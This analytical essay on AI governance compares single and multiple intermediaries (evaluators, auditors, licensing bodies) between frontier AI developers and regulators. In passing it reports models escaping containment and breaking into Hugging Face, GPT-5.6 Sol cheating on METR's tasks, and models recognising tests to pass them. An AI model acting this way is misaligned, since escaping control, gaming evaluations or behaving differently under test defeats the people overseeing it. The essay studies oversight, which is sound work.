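# Intermediaries between AI developers and regulators: one body or several competing ones

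## Who stands between AI developers and governments

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments increasingly have to judge whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether their developers have kept their safety promises. The developer has nearly everything a government would need to make these judgements. It holds the unreleased versions of the model, the training data and the records of what went wrong in testing, and it employs the people who understand them. Officials outside the company see the finished product and a report the company wrote about it.

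Without an intermediary, a government could ask the developer to publish everything, but some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out. The government could take the developer's word, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers, says that companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries. Or the government could do all the testing itself, though the same researchers would rather not rely on governments alone to have the expertise, staff and speed.

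Intermediaries are bodies that stand between AI developers and governments and test, check, certify or pass on information. People who think these bodies are necessary disagree about whether one should do the work or several should compete for it, and about what happens when a body has a financial stake in the result.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports a comparison with banking that Anthropic drew in October 2026. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator, while the evaluators who now have desks at AI companies mostly work for private organisations that the companies chose.

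*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the textbook picture of regulation, which has only a party that makes rules and a party that must follow them. The regulator sets the rules, the target is the person or firm whose conduct the rules aim to change, and the intermediary works between the two, for example by monitoring the target and reporting back. The regulator relies on the intermediary for something it lacks, such as technical skill or access. In financial auditing, a securities regulator requires a listed company to publish accounts, an accounting firm examines them, and the regulator and investors rely on the firm's opinion instead of examining the company's records themselves.

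An official who relies on an intermediary no longer needs to know the model, but does need to know whether the intermediary is competent and honest, and usually sees only its report. In AI, regulators also play only part of their usual role. When NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* appeared in autumn 2026, no law in force required developers to use outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. So the developer, and seldom the regulator, brings in the intermediary.

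### Evaluation, audit, certification, licensing

News reports use "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably. The work differs, though, and so does what a government can learn from it.

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, typically by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to a disclosure that NPR describes, OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four and cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions that evaluators need, states that an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more. Even a well-resourced evaluation supports only claims about a model under particular conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how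 humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from the results about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Evaluators also worry that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

An audit checks a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard, so it examines the company as much as the model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit evaluator, also does this kind of work. METR's *Featured Research* lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which describe how dangerous the company believes its own systems are. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

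The value of an audit depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" based on this. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and considers risks across the company. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet perform an audit at the third or fourth level. The levels matter to the choice between one assessor and several because five auditors at the lowest level would all be relying on what the company chose to give them.

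Certification turns a finding into a yes or no that outsiders can rely on without reading the report. UL Solutions, an American testing company, certifies electrical appliances, and makers may print the UL mark on products that pass. Frontier AI has no certification as settled as this. A mark has to refer to an agreed standard, and evaluators told NPR that the field has none, even for what a report should include.

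Under licensing, a public authority decides who may act as an assessor and can withdraw that permission. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers the firms that audit listed companies and can revoke their registration. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit whose standards the government would approve. Legislators have begun to move in this direction with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, and two California laws of September 2026 that provide for "independent verification organizations".

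### The bodies in late 2026

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed assessors, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the specialised evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC (2026), whose October report gives the clearest figures on their size.

METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The increase is large, though these figures overstate it somewhat, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, whereas the 2024 figure comes from a tax filing on money given. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

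Funding has not yet given outside evaluators much capacity. In July 2026, in one of the most serious incidents the industry had disclosed, OpenAI's models escaped containment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. For the outside investigation, OpenAI brought in three people, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

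Apollo Research focuses on whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a research nonprofit, examines model behaviour and the quality of the tests developers run. Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after seven years in policy research at OpenAI. It aims to argue for audits and work out how to do them. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch and was looking for $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

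Some evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

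Large professional-services firms entered late but bring far more money. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, became Anthropic's first embedded partner in September 2026. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, Accenture's share would be $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's total recent commitments. This investment is only an intention, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic, but a firm of that size could change who does most of the assessing.

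Governments have their own testers, called safety institutes. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both as outside testers, along with the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it gave third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model before release. Unlike the private evaluators, the institutes are funded by taxpayers and answer to a government, but they too got access by agreement with the company.

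Another body has so far only been proposed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision.

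### The pledges of September 2026

Until 2026, outside assessment was mostly a short test of a nearly finished model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. For GPT-5, in 2025, outside teams used their own methods to test, for example, whether the model would deceive its overseers or could plan laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from before the release, and could publish without it only about tests they ran independently on the released model. Time was also short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

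In early 2026, METR ran a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were launching a product. The participants controlled which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

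After the Hugging Face break-in, developers promised to give outside evaluators more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development and committed his company to "embedded" evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would follow, with "employee-like access" for outsiders. Anthropic explained a few days later that an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observes models during training, follows decisions about how to build and release them, and talks to staff directly. This lets the evaluator check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which someone testing a finished model cannot do. Anthropic added that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, or a settled system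 for funding them.

The White House then gave the practice a loose political endorsement. On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. The signatories commit to monitoring what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted by NPR). The one-page document is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNBC, it was still undecided who would fund the assessors, how much they would see and to whom they would report. Each company picks its own assessor and apparently also decides whether to use an auditor or an evaluator.

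### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors and it fears leaks. METR keeps the team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

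Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes publication terms that are generous by the standards of 2025. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without disclosing the redacted material. Anthropic and METR seem to have bargained over these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

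Few of Anthropic's other assessors have anything similar. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, but Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

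OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, and that the programme supports OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. The blogger thezvi describes the individual agreements, which differ considerably, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

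| Assessor and developer | Subject of the work | Terms on time and publication | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can contest publicly | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, alignment and safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR | Reuters |
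| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Team of six for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential material | thezvi |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope; a second assessment awaits agreement | thezvi |
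| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models | thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns | thezvi |

Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff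 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to attest. The contact rules matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in the autumn, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and cited violations of its policies on sensitive information.

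OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some of this is fair. The programme is a pilot, the assessors are credible, and Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and more time on site would not resolve that. Apollo will test specific claims about OpenAI's models and Transluce will examine the company's tests, so both involve some auditing, but the central task that Anthropic described for embedded evaluators in September is missing.

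### Six assessors and two clients

Anthropic and OpenAI have named six assessors between them, and METR serves both companies. Anthropic is in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Several assessors with different specialities and funding sources therefore already exist, and no law was needed to create a market for them.

There are far fewer organizations on the demand side. The Accord has six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. The two newest evaluations listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* are of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested each in partnership with its developer. An evaluator that wants to study the most capable unreleased models has to reach an agreement with one of a handful of companies, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and can choose another evaluator. Daniel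 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing alignment in which outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee has. In November, it agreed to study a single training run at OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Security and the novelty of the exercise may explain part of the difference. METR had obtained much broader access at Anthropic a month earlier, but that did not secure it the same terms at OpenAI.

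## What it means to have one intermediary or several

Four embedded assessors share the testing at OpenAI, each with its own question to answer. Besides testing, the work includes deciding what counts as a dangerous result, deciding who is competent to look for it, choosing which competent body gets the job, keeping the findings and reporting them to officials. A country can have one body for some of these tasks and several for others. In American financial auditing, for example, one board registers the audit firms, many firms do the audits, and each listed company chooses its own auditor.

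### Six functions

A function is consolidated when one body performs it for every developer and government concerned, and fragmented when two or more bodies perform it independently of one another.

| Function | Consolidation | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | One body decides what assessors must check and what result is acceptable | Assessors, developers or governments each use their own criteria |
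| Licensing assessors | One authority decides who may assess, and can withdraw permission | Several authorities license assessors, each under its own rules |
| Choosing the assessor | One authority assigns an assessor to each developer | Each developer chooses for itself |
| Testing | One body assesses every developer | Several bodies assess |
| Holding the results | One archive keeps all the findings, including the confidential ones | Each assessor or developer keeps its own |
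| Passing results to governments | Every government gets the findings through one channel | Each assessor or developer reports separately |

A function can also have no body performing it. For example, no public authority had licensed the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI brought in. The lack of a licensing authority is a problem for everyone who must rely on a report without knowing whether its author was competent, whereas ten authorities with conflicting rules would mostly burden developers and assessors.

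How an assessor is chosen matters even when every assessor is licensed. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, in *Enriching the RIT framework* (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target), emphasise how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. A licence only sets a minimum standard, so a developer free to choose among twenty licensed assessors can still pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this kind of assessor shopping.

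Holding the results is also a separate job from passing them on. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, should see the full audit report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. An official who receives only summaries from four assessors may be unable to tell whether two developers had the same problem. A single archive of full reports would allow that comparison, even if very few people had access to it.

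In practice the functions overlap. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) gives the example of the Marine Stewardship Council, a private programme for sustainable fisheries that relies on auditors to certify that fisheries follow its rules. The auditors became experts by applying the rules, and that expertise gave them influence over the rules' content. If one body tested every frontier model, it would probably shape much of the standard too, whoever had the formal power to set it.

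### Rivals, specialists and repeat testers

Several assessors can divide the testing in three ways. Rivals compete for the same job, so a developer that hires one doesn't need another. Specialists each do a different part of the job. Repeat testers redo a part that another assessor has done to see whether they get the same answer.

The effect of losing an assessor depends on its role. If it competes with others for the same work, the developer can replace it within weeks. If it is the only specialist in biological weapons, nobody checks for those risks once it leaves. If it repeats another assessor's tests, the remaining assessor's mistakes become less likely to come to light.

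OpenAI's four assessors are mainly specialists, so the programme does not provide four opinions on the same question. Specialists can also work under a single contract. Brundage and colleagues propose subcontracting or a consortium where one organisation lacks the expertise for a whole audit, so the developer would receive one audit carried out by several bodies.

Assessors that work as specialists under their present agreements can also be potential rivals for future ones. METR and Apollo, for example, both study whether models might act against their developers, and either could plausibly have done some of the other's work at OpenAI. Arguments about competition between assessors apply only to the extent that a developer could replace one with another.

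### What a broker gains

An intermediary gains advantages from its position between two sides, and sociologists have studied these advantages in networks of people. A broker links groups that otherwise have little contact. Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* calls the gap between such groups a structural hole. People on either side may know about each other, but they focus on their own work and hear different news.

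Burt compares two people, Robert and James, who have the same number of contacts. All of James's contacts belong to his own group. Robert also has close contacts in two other groups, and almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through him. He hears about things early and has some control over what each group learns about the others. METR's employees at Anthropic are in a similar position, since they know things about unreleased models that officials would like to know.

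Burt's data cover 841 observations of managers in five populations. Managers whose networks resembled Robert's tended to do better on measures such as evaluations, early promotion and bonuses. This is good evidence about careers in companies, but it applies only by analogy to organisations that test AI.

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), Georg Simmel, a founder of sociology, described two opposite ways a broker can use the position. The broker may help two parties deal with each other directly and so make himself unnecessary, or he may be a *tertius gaudens*, "the third who benefits", and use the division between them for his own ends. David Obstfeld later called the broker who brings people together a *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (2005).

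Obstfeld surveyed professional staff at a carmaker, and 152 of 440 replied. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, those more inclined to introduce colleagues or help them work together were more involved in innovation. Because brokers can also benefit from bringing people together, Kwon, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, a review of 170 studies, prefer to call the broker who keeps others apart *tertius separans*, "the third who separates". Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014) point out in *Brokerage as a process* that a broker's position does not determine the broker's behaviour. They add the conduit, a broker who only carries information across.

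### Which kind of broker an AI intermediary has reason to be

An AI assessor has a reason to keep developers and governments apart. Its access to developers is valuable because officials lack it. If a government had its own staff inside Anthropic, it would need METR less, and METR's donors might see less reason to fund the work. A commercial assessor would have more to lose, because it sells the knowledge or skills it gains through that access.

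Nonprofit assessors also have a reason to connect developers and regulators, since most of them exist to make AI risks better understood. Published reports help officials question a developer directly. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions also helps, because officials who see an objection know that something is missing and can ask for it.

Even a selfless assessor has to withhold some information, though, because it would soon lose its access if it passed on trade secrets or dangerous technical details. It is therefore more useful to judge an intermediary by whether it withholds more than secrecy requires, but outsiders can seldom check that.

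The length of the relationship may also matter. *How Do Brokers Broker?* (Quintane and Carnabuci, 2016) analysed email among the employees of a medium-sized organisation and repeated the analysis on other data. In short-term contacts, brokers were more likely than people in dense networks to carry information themselves, but in long-term relationships they were more likely to let the two sides exchange it directly. If this holds for AI, an embedded evaluator would be more likely to bring officials and developers together than one who gets two weeks with a model before its release. Email between colleagues is weak evidence for this, however, because colleagues rarely have an AI developer's legal and commercial reasons for secrecy.

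When several assessors compete, the developer can become what Simmel called the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who benefits from a rivalry between others. His broadest example is a buyer among competing sellers. The buyer can set conditions, and the sellers try to guess wishes the buyer has not expressed. Similarly, an assessor that hopes for the developer's next contract may soften a finding before anyone asks. A single assessor removes the developer's advantage but has more power itself, because developers and governments have no alternative. Assessors with different specialties are harder to play off against each other, since none can take over another's job.

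Simmel also describes a way to limit the buyer's advantage. English trades, such as shipbuilders and carpenters, fought over who had the right to do certain work, and employers could threaten each trade with hiring the other. The proposed solution was to fix a wage for each kind of work and let the employer choose the trade, so that employers could no longer use the choice to push wages down. In AI, a common standard and fixed fees could work similarly. Developers would still choose their assessors but would have less to gain from picking one over another.

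The sociologist James Coleman, whose view Burt contrasts with his own, thought the most valuable networks were those in which everyone is connected. People in such a network notice misconduct and can punish it together, whereas "reputation cannot arise in an open structure". An assessor that gives governments different accounts risks discovery if they compare what it told them. Connections that look wasteful may therefore help keep a broker honest.

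### Counting the links

Consolidation is attractive because fewer organisations have to deal with each other. For example, suppose there are six developers and ten governments, and a link is any relationship through which findings travel.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer deals with every government | 6 × 10 | 60 |
| One broker deals with everyone | 6 + 10 | 16 |
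| Four brokers each deal with everyone | 4 × (6 + 10) | 64 |
| Each developer uses one of four brokers, and each broker reports to every government | 6 + (4 × 10) | 46 |
| Each developer uses one of four brokers, and all four file into one shared registry | 6 + 4 + 10 | 20 |

One broker reduces the 60 links between six developers and ten governments to 16. Four brokers that each deal with every developer and government need 64 links, more than with no broker. If each developer uses only one of the four, the number falls to 46, and 40 of those links are the brokers' separate reports to the governments. A shared registry replaces these 40 with 14, four from the brokers to the registry and ten from the registry to the governments.

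Four assessors with a registry therefore save 40 of the 44 links that a single broker would save, and merging the assessors into one would save only four more. Most of the saving comes from the shared channel, which a field can have while keeping several assessors.

The registry also reduces the number of links when assessors specialize. If each developer uses all four assessors, which is closer to what OpenAI does, there are 24 links between developers and assessors, and the registry cuts the total from 64 to 38. The difference grows as governments join. An eleventh government would add six links under direct contact, four if each assessor reports separately, and one with a registry.

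Clearing houses in banking work on the same principle. Kwon and colleagues cite the Federal Reserve Bank in a major American city, through which many smaller banks transact with one another. The smaller banks avoid having to deal with each other directly, while remaining separate.

But the count treats all links as equal, even though some take far more work than others. Six people stationed at Anthropic for months count as one link, and so does an annual email to a ministry. Brokers also do more than connect people. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* lists "delegated monitoring", or watching someone on behalf of others, among their functions. Without an intermediary, ten governments might each test the same model, whereas one assessor could test it once for all of them. Avoiding that repeated work may matter more than reducing the number of links.

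The number of links doesn't measure the quality of the findings either, since a single tester needs only 16 links even if it is careless. A registry also adds a step between the person who saw the problem and the official who has to act, and Burt cites research by Wayne Baker that information gets worse as it passes along a chain of intermediaries. Simmel noticed that a recommendation loses force when it passes through several people, even if its content stays the same. A warning about a model could lose force in the same way.

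Trust and secrecy may decide whether a registry is possible. A government that distrusts the registry's host will want its own link to the assessors, and each separate link reduces the saving from having a registry. A registry with full reports on six developers would also be an attractive target for spies. Governments could limit that danger by letting it hold only summaries, but they would then lose much of their ability to compare the reports.

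### Four hard cases

The definitions are useful only if they can sort arrangements that the words "one" and "several" describe badly.

Suppose a government safety institute tests every frontier model sold in its country and no one else may. Testing is then consolidated in that country, so developers can't choose their assessor and there is nobody to license. But if ten governments each do this, a developer faces ten monopolies and the count is back at 60 links, so any claim that testing is consolidated has to specify the territory. Such an institute is an intermediary if it reports to a separate authority that decides what to do, but if it can block a model's release itself, it is the regulator.

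**One private body paid by the whole industry.** The standards body that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were reportedly discussing in 2026 might become an example. If all developers had to use it, it would consolidate testing, and probably the standard and the results too. If membership were voluntary, it would do this only for members. Pooled payment could make the body neutral between OpenAI and Google, as neither would be its only client. But consolidating testing in this way would not make the body independent of the industry or neutral between the industry and the public, because the developers together could still cut its budget. It could easily become what Kwon and colleagues call a "representative", a broker that belongs to one group and passes its knowledge to another.

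**Many assessors under one licensing authority.** In this arrangement, one authority licenses the many assessors that do the testing, so calling the whole arrangement "one" or "several" would be misleading. Brundage and colleagues favour a version with an accreditation programme that gives assessors different tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialities. How closely the arrangement resembles a single intermediary depends largely on what else the authority does. If it only issues licences, developers can still shop among the licensed assessors and keep the results scattered. If it also sets the standard, assigns the assessors, holds the reports and passes them to governments, it performs five of the six functions and only the testing is spread out.

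**Many assessors under many authorities.** This arrangement need not be completely fragmented. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose licensed private regulators that compete for developers' business. They expect these regulators to operate globally and obtain a licence in each jurisdiction. Jack Clark works at Anthropic. If a single firm won most of the business, testing would be largely consolidated while licensing remained fragmented, the reverse of the American arrangement for financial audits.

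Separate authorities can also share a common standard. Brès and colleagues describe how the International Organization for Standardization sets worldwide standards, while prospective auditors in most countries need accreditation through national arrangements. Medzini, in *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries*, describes a "fragmented, partly privatised network" of intermediaries in the European Union, although the EU's approach to product rules uses harmonised standards. Mutual recognition goes further. In Hadfield and Clark's version, one jurisdiction can accept the results when a private regulator in another tests against a common standard. The authorities stay separate and each can still refuse, but a developer may need only one assessment instead of ten.

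## The case for a single body

Mutual recognition spares developers repeated assessments only if governments trust each other's assessors. A single body that tested every frontier model for all governments would avoid this problem. The other arguments for such a body are that there are too few experts to staff several, that findings from different testers are hard to compare, that secrets are safer when fewer organizations hold them, and that developers can't pick a lenient assessor if there is only one.

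### Too few experts

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. If ten assessors each need a team for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, most of those teams will probably be weak. A single body could hire the best people in each field and give them enough work to keep their skills current.

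But a merger doesn't increase the number of experts. It saves their time only where they would otherwise have duplicated work, and it may drive some of them away. Experts who dislike the sole assessor's pay, location or management would have no other assessor to join, so many would presumably go to work for the developers.

The shortage of experts can also be an argument against concentrating them in one body. When California's legislature considered a seven-member commission to set standards for AI audits, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, suggests adding staff or specialist working groups. Unlike supporters of a single body, Hatheway would respond to the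 shortage with a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources, so that experts have somewhere to work outside the companies.

### Comparable results

Officials need to know whether one model is more dangerous than another, which is hard to tell if different assessors tested the two models in different ways. Having only one assessor may not fully solve this, because even one assessor can get very different results from the same model.

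In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
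| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

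Since the same assessor produced all three, fixing the problem requires a common scoring rule more than a common assessor, and several assessors can follow one rule. They would also have to use the same tasks and give models the same tools and computing power, and they might still disagree about what counts as cheating. A standards body could check whether their results agree by occasionally having all of them test the same model. If the results still differed widely after the assessors had agreed on the rules, the case for a single assessor would be much stronger.

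A common rule makes figures comparable, but they can still be wrong. METR already had a rule, and an official who saw only the 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could have ranked the model against older ones and badly misjudged what it can do.

### Secrets, time and the choice of assessor

Each additional assessor that receives a developer's secrets increases the risk that they will leak. Anthropic already withholds its models' architecture from METR because of this risk. With a single assessor, each developer would have to trust only one outside organisation.

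However, a single body would hold every developer's secrets, so one break-in could expose them all. With four specialists who each see only what they need, a break-in at one would expose less, but all four would need protection. Which arrangement is safer depends on how likely a break-in is at each organisation and how much it would reveal. Strict rules for handling information reduce the risk in both cases. For example, METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, and the policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would forbid evaluators from copying or keeping confidential information.

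Repeated testing also takes time, because a developer has to arrange access, answer questions and review redactions for each assessor, and there may be only two weeks before a release. Experts who merely repeat another team's tests could be examining a different model instead. These are good reasons to avoid routine duplication, including by several governments, but some repetition is useful. When METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. Another evaluator with different tasks might have filled the gap.

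The clearest advantage of a single body is that developers can't shop for an assessor, but this holds only if the law requires them to use it. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the sole assessor can go without one. Even a compulsory assessor has to agree with the developer on what it may see, unless the law settles that too. OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed, and could have done the same if METR had been the only evaluator. Assigning an assessor to each developer would also prevent shopping, without reducing the number of assessors to one.

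### Why a monopoly may reveal little

Two influential economic models of certifiers in general lead to conflicting conclusions about monopoly. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, a seller knows a product's quality but buyers do not. A certifier can find out the quality and decides how much to tell the buyers.

A simplified example shows why a certifier may tell buyers almost nothing. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, buyers pay a dollar amount equal to the quality they expect, and testing is free. The certifier charges every seller the same fee and gives the same certificate to all who pay.

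Buyers expect any seller with a decent product to get the certificate, so they assume that a product without one is worthless. A certified product could have any quality, so buyers pay the average value, $0.50. Even the seller of a worthless product will pay nearly $0.50 for the certificate, because without it the product would sell for nothing. The certifier collects almost $0.50 from every seller, and buyers learn nothing about which products are good.

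If the certifier revealed the exact quality instead, its most profitable flat fee would be $0.25, and only the better half of sellers would buy a certificate. It would earn an average of $0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

A rival can break this arrangement by offering the best sellers a certificate that shows how good their products are. Once they leave, the average quality behind the uninformative certificate falls, and buyers pay less for products that carry it. The next-best sellers then have a reason to leave too, and this can continue until buyers know the quality of every product. Lizzeri shows only that competition *can* lead to full disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the theory and evidence, Dranove and Jin (2010) call the effect of competition "ambiguous", partly because sellers can shop around among certifiers.

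Vague certificates also have causes other than monopoly. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a monopoly certifier that can charge more for better certificates can reveal everything and still earn its maximum profit. It has to blur its grades only if it charges a flat fee. Letting sellers choose the test can have a similar effect. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate. In their model, a monopolist sets a higher standard than sellers would choose, but fewer products are tested.

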